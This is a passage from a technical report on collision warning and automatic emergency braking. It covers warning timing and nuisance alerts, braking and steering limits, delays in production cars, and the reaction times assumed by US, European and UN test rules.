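Drivers also take longer to react when the alert comes earlier. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the early warning sounded 1.2 seconds before the late one, but drivers released the accelerator only 0.75 seconds sooner. Drivers who look up early see a situation that is not yet alarming and spend part of the extra time watching it develop. Unwarned drivers also react more slowly when the danger is less urgent. A warning formula with a fixed reaction time predicts that sounding the alert one second earlier will make the driver brake one second earlier, but in this experiment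 the gain was closer to 0.6 seconds.

### Why early warnings are mostly unnecessary

Jones and Hansman (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describe a trade-off in choosing when to warn. An earlier alert gives the driver more time, but it sounds in more situations that would have ended safely without it. For example, the car ahead may turn off the road, or the driver may have been about to brake.

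A warning system can give many unnecessary alerts because real emergencies are so rare. As an invented example, suppose a driver approaches a slower or stopped vehicle 10,000 times a year and fails to notice the danger in 10 of those approaches. The alert sounds in all 10, but not always early enough to help. In the other 9,990, the driver has the situation under control, and any alert is a nuisance alert.

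| Threshold | Dangerous approaches warned in time | Harmless approaches that set off an alert | Nuisance alerts a year | Share of all alerts that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 6 of 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 30% |
| Middle | 8 of 10 | 1% | 100 | 7% |
| Early | 9 of 10 | 5% | 500 | 2% |

The middle threshold gives no alert in 99% of harmless approaches, but the driver still gets ten nuisance alerts for every dangerous approach. Each step towards an earlier warning adds more nuisance alerts per extra emergency helped than the last. Moving from the late threshold to the middle one helps in two more emergencies and adds 90 nuisance alerts, or 45 for each. Moving from the middle threshold to the early one helps in one more emergency and adds 400.

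These alerts can reduce safety as well as comfort. Matsuoka, Nojiri and colleagues, in *Novel Interfaces That Enhance a Driver's Ability to Perceive Forward Collision Risks*, warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms ignore a correct one. *Age and Gender Differences in Time to Collision at Braking* (2014) says that drivers who get too many nuisance alerts may stop trusting the system and turn it off.

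In the invented example, the early threshold helps in nine emergencies a year and the late one in six. If a third of drivers switched off or ignored the early system, and all drivers kept using the late one, the two would prevent the same number of crashes. The middle threshold would then prevent more than either, as long as more than three quarters of drivers kept using it.

The experiments on warned drivers provide almost no evidence about this loss of trust. The truck drivers and those in the balloon-car test each got one surprise alert, which was justified. Lee and colleagues' drivers got three warnings in half an hour, all correct. The researchers still suspected that some drivers had ignored the warning, because 46 of the 159 warned events fell into the two groups with the least effective responses.

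That suspicion is not well supported. In 36 of the 46 events the driver got the late warning, and in most of those the driver released the accelerator about when someone reacting normally to a late warning would.

### Warning in stages

One way around the trade-off is to give a mild alert early and an urgent one late, so that an unnecessary early alert does little harm. Jones and Hansman tried this in a simulator with hazards such as an oncoming car turning across the driver's path. Drivers who got both alerts avoided more hazards than those who got only the late one, and they responded earlier and more consistently. They also reported high trust and acceptance.

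*Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems* describes a system that gives a first-stage alert at a TTC of 3 to 5 seconds and a second-stage alert below 3 seconds. The system gives neither alert if the car is travelling below 15 km/h or closing at less than 1 m/s, which prevents some nuisance alerts in slow traffic.

Matsuoka and colleagues at Honda replaced the separate stages with a signal that grows continuously with the risk. They tested four versions on 17 people in a simulator: a red patch on the instrument display that brightened, road noise that got louder, a seat belt that tightened and a seat that vibrated faster. They compared these with a conventional light that flashed at a TTC of 1.8 seconds.

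When the car ahead braked at 0.4 g while drivers were busy with a touchscreen, those with the growing signals began to brake 0.67 to 1.33 seconds sooner. The red patch worked best, and drivers found it useful and pleasant. It made them look up 1.65 seconds sooner but brake only 1.33 seconds sooner, so here too they used part of the extra time to assess the situation.

In a second test the researchers asked the same people to imagine that they were late for a flight, which encouraged them to follow too closely. The car ahead slowed only gently. None of the four signals got a positive rating for satisfaction, and only the vibrating seat clearly made the more aggressive drivers keep a longer gap. The drivers disliked the signals most when the danger was mild, which is when an early signal is most often active.

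Honda's test and Jones and Hansman's test each compared giving drivers both an early and a late signal with giving them only the late one. The results show that earlier information helps, but not that staged warnings are better than a single early alert.

The driver also has to notice an early warning. *Forward Collision Warning* (2016) describes a two-stage system tested on 39 drivers with an average age of 35 and 37 with an average age of 77. A red bar flashed over the rear bumper of the car ahead at a TTC of 4 seconds, and a tone followed at 2 seconds. For a driver approaching a stopped car at 25 m/s, the bar appears 100 m away. If the driver takes two seconds to react, 50 m remain, and stopping in that distance requires braking at 6.25 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road. If the same driver reacted only to the tone, they would reach the stopped car just as they began to brake.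 The driver therefore has to respond to the bar to avoid a crash, but may miss it when looking away, as the drivers in the balloon-car test missed the light.

### Directional alerts and alerts that adapt

A directional alert also tells the driver where the hazard is. Jones and Hansman argue that this helps the driver find the hazard faster and shows why the alert sounded, which should preserve trust even when no action was necessary. The review *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* gives some support for the point about trust, reporting that older drivers were more forgiving of false alarms when they understood the cause. Jones and Hansman's main result is for early alerts in general, so it does not show how much the directional information contributed.

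Another approach is to track the driver's eyes and withhold the alert while the driver is looking at the road. This would remove many nuisance alerts, but its safety depends on how much attentive drivers gain from a warning, and the evidence conflicts. CAMP found no benefit for drivers who were already looking ahead. In a second experiment, with 20 undistracted drivers, Lee and colleagues found that an early warning cut collisions from about 14% to under 1%. The effect is large but represents only about three collisions. Matsuoka and colleagues propose a more cautious approach, using an eye-tracking camera to stop the signal as soon as the driver has responded. One of their participants complained that the belt loosened too slowly after braking.

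Warning timing could also be adjusted for the driver's age. Aksan (2015) tested a warning with fixed settings in a simulated town where a pedestrian stepped into the road, and older drivers responded more slowly than younger ones at several points. Alerting older drivers earlier would make up for some of this delay, but it would also cause more nuisance alerts, and age predicts an individual's reaction time only roughly. Adjusting to each driver's measured reaction time would be more precise, but Matsuoka and colleagues point out that reaction times are hard to measure on the road because the same person reacts differently in different situations.

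Designers can instead base the warning's timing on when drivers would normally brake, sometimes called the comfort boundary, as CAMP did. In a test-track experiment in Germany, 31 drivers in a real car at 50 km/h wore a headset that showed a cyclist crossing ahead. For 20 of them, the alert came at a TTC of 2.6 seconds, about when people typically brake for such a cyclist. For the other 11, it came at 1.7 seconds, later than nearly everyone brakes.

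The drivers knew that the cyclist was coming and had been told not to brake before the alert. They braked 1.32 seconds after the earlier alert and 0.65 seconds after the later one. The researchers had expected drivers to prefer the later alert, but drivers typically rated its timing "too late" and the earlier alert's timing "just right", and they found neither alert disturbing. The result supports using the point at which drivers normally brake as a reference for timing alerts, but not waiting until well after it. If the alert came 1.7 seconds before impact, a distracted driver who needed two seconds to react would hit the cyclist without braking.

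### What warnings achieve on the road

The review of technologies for older drivers cites projections that collision warning could prevent up to 20% of all US crashes, or 1.2 million a year, if every vehicle had it. The review's definition of collision warning includes systems that also apply the brakes.

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warning and automatic braking. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than comparable cars with neither system, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often.

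The 27% is far below the 81% that Lee and colleagues found with their early warning. In their simulator, the system always detected the car ahead, and drivers could not switch the warning off and were nearly always alert enough to respond. They also discouraged steering and chose situations where a prompt reaction would prevent the crash. On the road, some drivers are asleep or drunk, some have learned to ignore the warning, and some get it too late to stop.

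## How automatic braking is timed around the driver

A driver who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs a warning 4.5 seconds before the car would hit the broken-down van at 90 km/h. Automatic braking at 9 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, can start 1.4 seconds before impact and still stop the car. Removing the driver's reaction time accounts for 2 seconds of the 3.1-second difference, and harder braking accounts for the other 1.1.

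Designers also delay automatic braking to give the driver a chance to act first. According to a Volvo owner's manual, *Collision warning system*, the company's automatic braking activates "as late as possible" to avoid unnecessary intervention.

### From sensor to brake

An automatic system doesn't need time to move a foot to the brake, but it has its own delays. Radar or cameras first have to detect the object. Radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, and closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. A single camera cannot measure distance directly but is better for identifying the object, so many cars combine the two.

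Software then links successive measurements of the same object (tracking) and sorts it into a type such as car or pedestrian (classification). The computer next checks that the object is real, lies in the car's path and will soon be too close to avoid (confirmation). It sends the brake command only after these checks, and the brakes then need time to build up pressure.

Confirming a collision risk takes time because the system has to measure it repeatedly. *Automated Emergency Brake Systems*, a TRL review for the European Commission by Grover, Knight and colleagues (2008), reports that Honda's 2006 system reassessed the risk about every 0.02 seconds. At that rate, a system that needed ten positive results in a row would brake about 0.2 seconds later than one that acted on the first.

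*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) quotes delays from Hamberg and colleagues for a car at 120 km/h: 0.17 seconds to sense that braking is necessary, about 0.05 seconds of detection error and 0.2 seconds for the brakes. These total 0.42 seconds, during which the car travels 14 m. The same source puts a human driver's reaction time at 0.7 seconds, which is close to Green's estimate for drivers who know the signal is coming but much too short for surprised drivers.

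Brakes can take longer than 0.2 seconds to take full effect. Manufacturers told Grover and colleagues that brake pressure in a car peaks 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after the command, and that full deceleration may take 0.5 to 1.0 seconds because the car's weight has to shift and the tyres have to respond. TRL estimated the time to full deceleration at 0.37 seconds from its own track measurements. Trucks with air brakes respond more slowly. In one TRL comparison, a truck with purely pneumatic brakes began to slow 0.75 seconds after the driver pressed the pedal, and one with electronically controlled brakes began to slow after 0.40 seconds.

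A car can shorten this delay by pushing the brake pads lightly against the discs as soon as a collision looks possible. One supplier claimed that this cuts the time to full pressure to between 0.12 and 0.20 seconds. Nissan's engineers calculated that if a driver travelling at 50 km/h notices an obstacle 20 m ahead, saving 0.1 seconds reduces the impact speed from 22 km/h to 17 km/h. The driver hardly feels the pads move, so the action causes little disturbance if no collision develops.

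### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Without the reaction time, the stopping distance is v²/(2a). Dividing by the speed v gives the TTC at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash:

TTC = v/(2a)

A driver can also swerve. If the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate a_y, it moves w = ½·a_y·t² to the side in time t. The last moment to steer is therefore

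t = √(2w/a_y)

The last moment to brake comes earlier as speed rises, but the last moment to steer does not depend on speed at all. With a sidestep of 2 m and a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², it is always 0.82 seconds before impact. With braking at 9 m/s², the two moments coincide at

v = 2a·√(2w/a_y) = 2 × 9 × 0.82 ≈ 14.7 m/s

or about 53 km/h. Above that speed, a driver who can no longer stop in time can still steer round the object. The last column of the table shows what happens if full braking starts only when steering has become impossible too.

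| Speed towards a stopped car | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Result of braking at the last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.46 s | 0.82 s | stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.82 s | stops in time |
| 70 km/h | 1.08 s | 0.82 s | hits at 35 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 1.39 s | 0.82 s | hits at 58 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 1.85 s | 0.82 s | hits at 90 km/h |

Real cars take longer to brake or swerve than the formula predicts, because braking and sideways acceleration take time to build up. When TRL steered a car as sharply as the tyres allowed at 80 km/h, it took 1.02 seconds to move 1.8 m sideways. The formula gives 0.77 seconds for the same distance, even though it assumes a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² and the car reached about 9 m/s². *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* likewise treats a swerve that starts 0.6 seconds before impact as too late, even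 on a dry road.

In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems to Complement Autonomous Emergency*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues simulated a compact car with realistic brake and steering delays. For a stopped car straight ahead, braking was the better choice up to 50 km/h and steering was better from 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, braking had to start at least 1.09 seconds before impact to avoid the collision, and steering at least 1.01 seconds before. The two delays largely cancel out, so the simple formulas are about right on the speed at which steering becomes the better choice.

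The speed at which steering becomes the better choice also depends on how far the car has to move sideways. It was 50 km/h when the stopped car blocked only half the width of the simulated car, and 40 km/h for a pedestrian at the edge of the car's path. For a pedestrian running across, steering did not work at any speed.

### Why early braking is contentious at high speed

At 90 km/h, there is just over half a second when the car must brake to avoid a collision but the driver could still avoid it by swerving. Automatic braking in that interval may interrupt a driver who is about to change lanes, and it uses up tyre grip that the driver would need for steering. In the balloon-car experiment in the previous section, 16 of the 17 drivers who avoided the car did so by steering.

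Early designers mostly let the driver choose how to avoid a collision. A 2005 Japanese guideline, described by Grover and colleagues, allowed automatic braking only when the driver could no longer avoid the collision by either braking or steering. The table shows that under this policy, a distracted driver travelling at 120 km/h who was never going to steer would hit the stopped car at 90 km/h.

The same guideline assumes that, in ordinary driving, car drivers who steer around an obstacle start at least 1.4 seconds before they would reach it, which weakens the case for waiting so long. At 90 km/h, that is also the last moment when braking can still prevent the collision. Up to about that speed, a system that waited until the last moment to brake would rarely interrupt an ordinary lane change, although it could still interfere with an emergency swerve. At 120 km/h, it would have to brake 1.85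 seconds before impact, when some drivers are still preparing for an ordinary lane change.

Automatic steering would avoid some of this conflict. Van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues (2022) describe such a system in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System*. Its software estimates what the car can do, plans several paths round the obstacle, checks each for risk and starts the manoeuvre according to a "time-to-evade". The researchers tested it in simulation and field trials. Unlike braking, automatic steering needs free space beside the obstacle.

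### Warning, light braking and full braking

Most cars go through several stages before braking fully. Honda's 2006 system sounded a warning about 3 seconds before a collision. At about 2 seconds it braked lightly, tugged the driver's seat belt and repeated the warning. It braked hard only after classifying the collision as unavoidable.

Light braking gives the driver a warning they can feel, and it slows the car while leaving most of the grip for steering. In a simple model, the tyres have one limit for braking and cornering combined. If that limit is 9 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² leaves √(9² − 4²) ≈ 8.1 m/s² for steering, but braking at 8 m/s² leaves only 4.1 m/s².

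Grover and colleagues found that systems with weaker automatic braking tended to brake earlier, which partly made up for the lower force. They found no research showing whether braking early and lightly or late and hard worked better overall. Truck makers had all chosen full braking, which makes sense because a laden truck may roll over if the driver swerves, and often has no room to swerve.

Cars also add braking when the driver brakes too gently. Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars, calls this dynamic brake support and defines it as amplifying the driver's braking when a collision is likely. The 2006 Mercedes S-Class calculated the deceleration needed to avoid the collision and applied it as soon as the driver touched the pedal. Honda made this support easier to trigger from about 2 seconds before impact, and Lexus from 1.5 seconds.

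Data from recorders in crashed cars suggest that many drivers need help with braking. Kusano and Gabler (2011), in *Method for Estimating Time to Collision at Braking in Real-World, Lead Vehicle*, analysed 59 crashes into stopped vehicles. Twelve drivers apparently never braked. The other 47 started braking on average 1.1 to 1.4 seconds before impact, and their deceleration averaged only 0.52 g (5.1 m/s²) where the data allowed a calculation. At that rate, a driver who starts braking 1.25 seconds before impact can stop in time only from below 46 km/h, compared with 81 km/h at 9 m/s².

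Waiting for the driver therefore makes sense up to a point. Most of these drivers did act, but so late that a car with automatic braking might already have started to brake. Another Volvo manual, Volvo Cars' *Collision warning*, describes the current sequence, in which the car strengthens a weak press on the brake pedal and brakes automatically only if the driver has taken no action.

Over time, manufacturers have made automatic braking earlier and stronger. The 2006 S-Class braked by itself at no more than 4 m/s². By 2010, Volvo had a system that used full braking force. It could avoid collisions at up to 35 km/h and reduce the impact speed by up to 35 km/h when travelling faster, according to *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection* (Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson, 2010).

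### How soon production cars brake

Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, tested ten cars built between 2019 and 2022. A pedestrian dummy walked out from behind a fence at 5 km/h while each car approached at 20 or 30 mph (32 or 48 km/h) and its driver did not brake. Taylor measured the total time from when half the dummy was visible, 1.4 to 1.8 seconds before impact, until the car reached full braking.

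The median was 1.17 seconds. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.88 seconds, a tenth took more than 1.50, and the full range was 0.76 to 1.97. The fastest car, a BMW iX, averaged just under 0.9 seconds at both speeds, while a Volkswagen Golf averaged up to 1.9. Cars with only a camera did no better or worse than those that also had radar.

These times are no shorter than those of an attentive driver. Drivers in the TRL simulator took an average of 0.85 seconds to react to emerging hazards. Adding 0.3 seconds for the brakes gives almost exactly Taylor's median, although many of those drivers had already been watching the hazard. In this situation, automatic braking mainly helps drivers who are not looking. Because the times overlap, an accident investigator often cannot tell from timing alone whether the driver or the car braked.

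Brake build-up accounted for little of the 1.17 seconds. The cars lost only 1.8 mph (0.8 m/s) during the median run. If deceleration rose steadily to 9 m/s², losing that much speed would take about 0.2 seconds, leaving nearly a second before braking began.

Taylor's method cannot separate processing time from deliberate delay. At 30 mph the last moment to brake is about 0.75 seconds before impact, so a car with a late threshold may have delayed braking even after its computer had recognized the dummy. Taylor also moved the fence further from the path of the slower cars, which made the dummy visible sooner and gave those cars more time to delay braking.

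The cars did not brake automatically in 12 of the 207 runs. All 12 involved the Golf, which braked in 53% of its runs, or a Land Rover Discovery Sport, which braked in 79%. Taylor tested only one hired car of each model, so a badly adjusted sensor could be the cause.

In the NHTSA report *Assessing the Effect of Test Target Offset on Forward Collision Warning*, Snyder, Forkenbrock and colleagues (2025) recorded both the warning and the start of braking in three older cars. They drove each car towards a foam car directly ahead or half a car's width to one side. They counted braking as started once deceleration reached 0.25 g. The table gives the TTC in seconds for a stopped target at 25 mph (40 km/h), with three runs in each position.

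| Car | Warning, target centred | Braking, centred | Braking, target to the left | Braking, target to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes E300 (2017) | 2.32–2.35 | 1.04–1.08 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Nissan Leaf (2018) | 2.02–2.05 | 1.78–1.93 | 1.43–1.55 | 1.78–1.88 |
| Volvo S90 (2017) | 2.51–2.61 | 1.09–1.17 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.87–0.96 |

The braking figures allow for the deceleration already under way, so they are slightly longer than the gap divided by the closing speed. After correcting for that, the Mercedes braked about 1.4 seconds after its warning, the Volvo about 1.6 seconds and the Nissan about half a second. In most experiments, warned drivers took an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to brake. A typical driver would therefore reach the pedal at about the time the Mercedes or Volvo braked, or just before, but the Nissan would nearly always brake before the driver did.

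Moving the target sideways did not change when any of the cars gave a warning, but it delayed braking in the Mercedes and the Volvo. The effect was largest in the Volvo at 15 mph (24 km/h), where TTC at braking fell from about 0.9 seconds with the target centred to between 0.42 and 0.59 seconds with the target to the left. Braking would be expected to come later if the designers had allowed for steering, because halving the sidestep from 2 m to 1 m moves the last moment to steer from 0.82 to 0.58 seconds before collision. Less certainty about whether the target was in the car's path would also delay braking.

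A car that braked early in one test did not always brake early in another. When the target drove ahead at 25 or 35 mph and then slowed at 0.3 g, the Nissan braked at a TTC of 0.72 to 0.87 seconds and touched the target in 15 of 18 runs. The Mercedes avoided the target in every test.

The US regulator NHTSA explains in its 2024 Federal Register notice that its rule lets manufacturers decide when and how hard the car brakes, as long as the car does not touch the test target.

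### False braking and the driver behind

An unnecessary warning annoys the driver, but unnecessary braking can also cause a crash, because the driver behind still needs a full human reaction time. Manufacturers told Grover and colleagues that avoiding false detections was difficult and one of their most important aims. The researchers found almost no figures on how often they occurred. The 50% reduction in crashes with automatic braking, reported in the previous section, does not measure this risk because it counts only crashes in which the equipped car ran into another.

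Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and the one in front brakes at a_L for a short time T, then carries on at its new speed. It has lost Δ = a_L·T. If the driver behind reacts after a time t that is at least as long as T and then brakes at a_F, the gap must be at least

R = Δ·(t − T/2) + Δ²/(2a_F)

The first term is the gap lost before the follower brakes, and the second is the gap lost while the follower slows to the front car's speed. If the front car brakes to a standstill, the stopping-distance formula for two cars applies instead. The table gives the smallest safe gap at 90 km/h for a follower who brakes at 6 m/s².

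| Braking by the car in front | Follower reacts in 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² for 1 second | 2 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| 9 m/s² for half a second | 5 m | 7 m | 10 m |
| 9 m/s² for 1 second | 11 m | 16 m | 20 m |
| 9 m/s² to a standstill | 42 m | 55 m | 67 m |

A follower with a one-second headway is 25 m behind. That gap is enough to avoid a collision after any of the short bursts of braking, even if the follower takes two seconds to react, but not if the car ahead brakes to a stop. A follower who reacts in 1.5 seconds would hit the stopping car at a closing speed of about 59 km/h. The risk from a false detection therefore depends heavily on how hard the car brakes and how quickly it releases the brakes.

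The following driver also can't anticipate false braking, because the road ahead is clear. In the four simulator studies of unexplained braking described earlier, average reaction times ranged from 1 to 3 seconds. The closest followers reacted soonest but started with the least room.

Late, hard automatic braking demands more of the follower than early braking by an attentive driver, even when the danger is real. If the front driver had stopped at 3.5 m/s², a follower reacting in 1.5 seconds would have needed a gap of 9 m, instead of the 55 m needed with automatic braking. Often, though, the front driver would not have braked at all. A car that hits the van at full speed may stop almost at once, and the follower would then need about 90 m. Automatic braking for a real danger can therefore protect the car behind as well, while false braking only adds risk.

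Designers can help the driver behind in several ways. The S-Class braked only as hard as needed to avoid the collision, which Mercedes said would give drivers behind more time to react. Some 2007 Volvo and Ford models flashed their brake lights when the driver failed to brake hard enough. The review that quotes Hamberg and colleagues suggests that a car could also announce its braking by radio, so that an equipped car behind could start to brake without first detecting the change in speed.

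Automatic braking in the following car would help most if it started immediately. With a delay of 0.42 seconds and the same braking rate as the car in front, the following car would need a gap of only 11 m at 90 km/h. But designers delay automatic braking to give the driver a chance to act, so the following car needs a larger gap.

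## Time limits in regulations and safety tests

Rules and tests for collision warning and automatic braking set values that a tester can measure, such as the time to collision (TTC) by which a warning must have sounded or the delay before a machine presses the brake pedal. They seldom specify a driver's reaction time, but each value implies one, nearly always less than two seconds.

### The US warning test

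The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) is the consumer rating scheme run by the US regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA's *Forward Collision Warning System Confirmation Test* (2013) sets out three track tests, all with the car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h, or 20.1 m/s). In the first, the car approaches a parked car on a straight, dry road in daylight. The warning must come at a time to collision (TTC) of at least 2.1 seconds, when the parked car is still at least 42 m away.

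A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has 0.6 seconds left, or 12 m. Stopping in that distance would take

a = v/(2 × 0.6 s) = 20.1/1.2 ≈ 17 m/s²

The procedure requires a surface with a peak friction coefficient of 0.9, which allows a deceleration of about 9 m/s². The driver would therefore need nearly twice the available grip. The table shows the outcome for other reaction times, ignoring the delay in the brakes.

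| Reaction time | Distance left when braking starts | Deceleration needed to stop | Impact speed when braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 26 m | 7.7 m/s² | stops in time |
| 1.0 s | 22 m | 9.1 m/s² | 26 km/h |
| 1.2 s | 18 m | 11.2 m/s² | 39 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 12 m | 16.8 m/s² | 52 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 2 m | 101 m/s² | 69 km/h |

A designer who allowed the driver 2 seconds to react and assumed braking at 5 m/s² would sound the warning at 81 m, almost twice as far away.

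In another test, the car approaches one travelling at a steady 20 mph (32 km/h), and the warning must come at a TTC of at least 2.0 seconds. In the remaining test, both cars travel at 45 mph, 30 m apart, until the lead car brakes at 0.3 g. The warning must come at a TTC of at least 2.4 seconds, which NHTSA calculates by assuming that the lead car keeps braking. The usual calculation, the gap divided by the closing speed, gives about 3.8 seconds at the same moment.

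The next table shows how long the driver can take to react in each test and still avoid a collision, if the warning comes at the minimum. The time for the test with a braking leader is based on the leader braking at the full 0.3 g immediately.

| Car ahead | Minimum TTC | Gap at the warning | Time to react, braking at 5 m/s² | Time to react, braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 2.1 s | 42 m | 0.1 s | 0.8 s |
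| Slower, at 20 mph | 2.0 s | 22 m | 0.9 s | 1.3 s |
| Braking at 0.3 g | 2.4 s | 23 m | 0.8 s | 1.5 s |

The time limit is tightest when the car ahead is stopped, because the driver must slow down the most. A driver who brakes firmly, but not as hard as possible, has almost no time to react.

### What a minimum of 2.1 seconds can achieve

NHTSA does not explain how it derived the three values in the procedure. It lists the 1999 CAMP report among its references, but CAMP's work suggests much earlier warnings. In both of CAMP's later models, a driver approaching a stopped car at 45 mph starts to brake about 63 m away from it. NCAP allows the warning to come a full second after that.

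The procedure sets a low minimum because its stated purpose is to confirm that a car has a working warning system. The minimum is not a recommended setting. It excludes cars that fail to detect a stopped vehicle or that warn when hardly anyone could respond, but it lets manufacturers warn late to limit nuisance alerts.

A warning given at the minimum time can still reduce harm. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² hits the parked car at 52 km/h instead of 72 km/h, with a little over half the kinetic energy. Steering may avoid the collision. The 2 m sidestep from the previous section takes 0.82 seconds, which leaves the driver almost 1.3 seconds to react.

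In the balloon-car experiment by Forkenbrock and colleagues, the alert also came at a TTC of 2.1 seconds, and the drivers were distracted. About a third of the drivers with a beep or belt alert avoided the balloon car, nearly all by steering.

Cars on sale can warn drivers earlier than the minimum requirement. The three cars that Snyder and colleagues drove towards a stopped target at 25 mph warned at times to collision (TTCs) of 2.0 to 2.6 seconds. At that speed, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking by a TTC of 0.7 seconds to avoid a collision, so drivers of these cars would have had 1.3 to 1.9 seconds to react.

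Passing the test does not guarantee that the driver will get even the minimum warning time. The car needs to succeed in only five of seven runs, and if the driver can adjust the warning's timing, only one setting has to pass. A car could pass on its earliest setting and warn later on the one its owner uses. NHTSA closed one gap in March 2014, when it stopped accepting an electronic signal on the car's internal network as proof of a warning. Testers now have to record the actual sound, light or vibration, so any delay between the computer's decision and the alert makes the measured warning later.

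NHTSA revised the program in 2024, adding pedestrian automatic braking and other systems. The figures above are from the 2013 procedure.

### A driver who always takes one second

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), the US rule on automatic emergency braking, sets no minimum time to collision (TTC) for the warning. According to the eCFR, a car approaching another vehicle must warn the driver and "subsequently" brake by itself, without touching the vehicle ahead. The pedestrian requirement omits "subsequently", so it seems to allow the warning and the braking to start together.

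The test procedure accounts for human reaction time. In some runs the tester does not brake, and the car must avoid a stopped vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h. In others, at 70 to 100 km/h, the tester releases the accelerator within 0.5 seconds of the warning and applies the brake 1.0 ± 0.1 seconds after the warning. These runs check whether the car adds enough braking to the driver's own.

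At the higher speeds, the one-second delay can indirectly determine how early a car must warn the driver. Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 100 km/h and brakes at 0.7 g, but only once the driver presses the pedal. It must start braking at a TTC of 2.0 seconds to avoid a collision, and the simulated driver takes 1.0 second to respond, so the warning must come at a TTC of 3.0 seconds. If a real driver takes 1.5 seconds instead, the car will hit the stopped vehicle at about 50 km/h. If the driver takes 2 seconds, it will hit at about 70 km/h.

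A manufacturer can avoid depending on the driver by making the car brake automatically in time, and the standard requires automatic braking to operate at these speeds. The car would then pass even if the warning came just before the braking. The rule therefore sets a required result, and the assumed one-second driver reaction matters only if the car needs the driver's help to achieve it.

Euro NCAP has used a similar simulated driver in its tests of collision warning between cars. A machine presses the pedal 1.2 seconds after the warning and brakes at about 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, the warning would have to come at a TTC of 2.9 seconds for the machine to stop the car in time without help from the car's own systems. The longer delay and gentler braking favour cars that warn early.

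Using one fixed delay makes a test repeatable, which matters more in a rating or legal requirement than representing every driver. But it also gives designers a reason to tune the system to that delay. A car that barely passes when the driver reacts in one second may do much worse when the driver takes 1.5 seconds, and the test would not show this.

### Warning before braking in the UN rules

Two United Nations regulations, which many countries outside the US apply, instead fix the interval between the warning and the emergency braking.

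UN Regulation 152 covers cars and vans. As adopted in 2020, it requires a collision warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. If the system cannot predict the collision that early, such as when someone steps out from behind a parked van, the warning must come no later than the braking.

UN Regulation 131 covers trucks and buses. Its 01 series of amendments requires heavy trucks and coaches to give one kind of warning, such as a sound, at least 1.4 seconds before emergency braking, and a second kind at least 0.8 seconds before. Emergency braking may not begin while the time to collision (TTC) is more than 3 seconds.

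Neither rule directly sets how long before impact the warning must come, because that depends on when the vehicle brakes. If a car travelling at 60 km/h brakes at 9 m/s² at the last possible moment, it starts braking 0.9 seconds before impact, so the warning must come at a TTC of 1.7 seconds. A truck travelling at 80 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s² has to start braking 1.9 seconds before impact, so its first warning must come at a TTC of 3.3 seconds.

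The most useful comparison is with the drivers CAMP surprised with an alert while they were looking away. Half of them braked within 0.92 seconds.

| Rule or test | Interval | CAMP drivers who braked within it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152 | 0.8 s from warning to automatic braking | fewer than half |
| FMVSS 127 | 1.0 s from warning to simulated braking | just over half |
| Euro NCAP | 1.2 s from warning to simulated braking | about 85% |
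| UN Regulation 131 | 1.4 s from first warning to automatic braking | 85 to 95% |

This comparison favors drivers, because the average reaction time in most other experiments was 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. With only 0.8 seconds' warning, a typical car driver will not brake before the car does, but a typical truck driver has a fair chance of reaching the pedal first.

A short interval between the warning and automatic braking matters less if the vehicle can then stop by itself. When automatic braking only reduces the impact speed, the short interval is serious because earlier braking by the driver would have prevented the collision. Unlike UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, none of these rules compares the vehicle's performance with that of a careful human driver.

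A longer compulsory interval between warning and braking would force the car either to warn earlier, when a collision was less certain, or to delay braking until the interval had passed. According to the Federal Register notice of FMVSS 127, the US National Transportation Safety Board supported compulsory warnings but insisted that they must never delay automatic braking. UN Regulation 152 addresses this problem through its exception for collisions that the car cannot predict.

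### How the warning must sound

FMVSS 127 specifies the form of the warning in detail but not its timing. The eCFR text requires a tone of at least 800 Hz that pulses 6 to 12 times a second and is 15 to 30 decibels louder than the average noise in the car. Music must stop or drop almost to that noise level. The car must also show a steady red symbol close to the driver's line of sight.

NHTSA aimed to shorten the time a driver needs to notice and understand the alert. In 2023 it tested six vehicles from different manufacturers and found that each used a different visual signal. Five had alerts quieter than the proposed level.

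Many carmakers wanted to keep their own warning designs. Volkswagen pointed out that owner's manuals explain them, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said that existing warnings already prevented crashes despite their differences. In the institute's study, cars from three of five manufacturers had significantly fewer rear-end crashes with a warning than without one. NHTSA replied in the Federal Register notice that the study did not examine which features made some warnings work better, and cited a British survey in which only 29% of motorists had read their manual in full.

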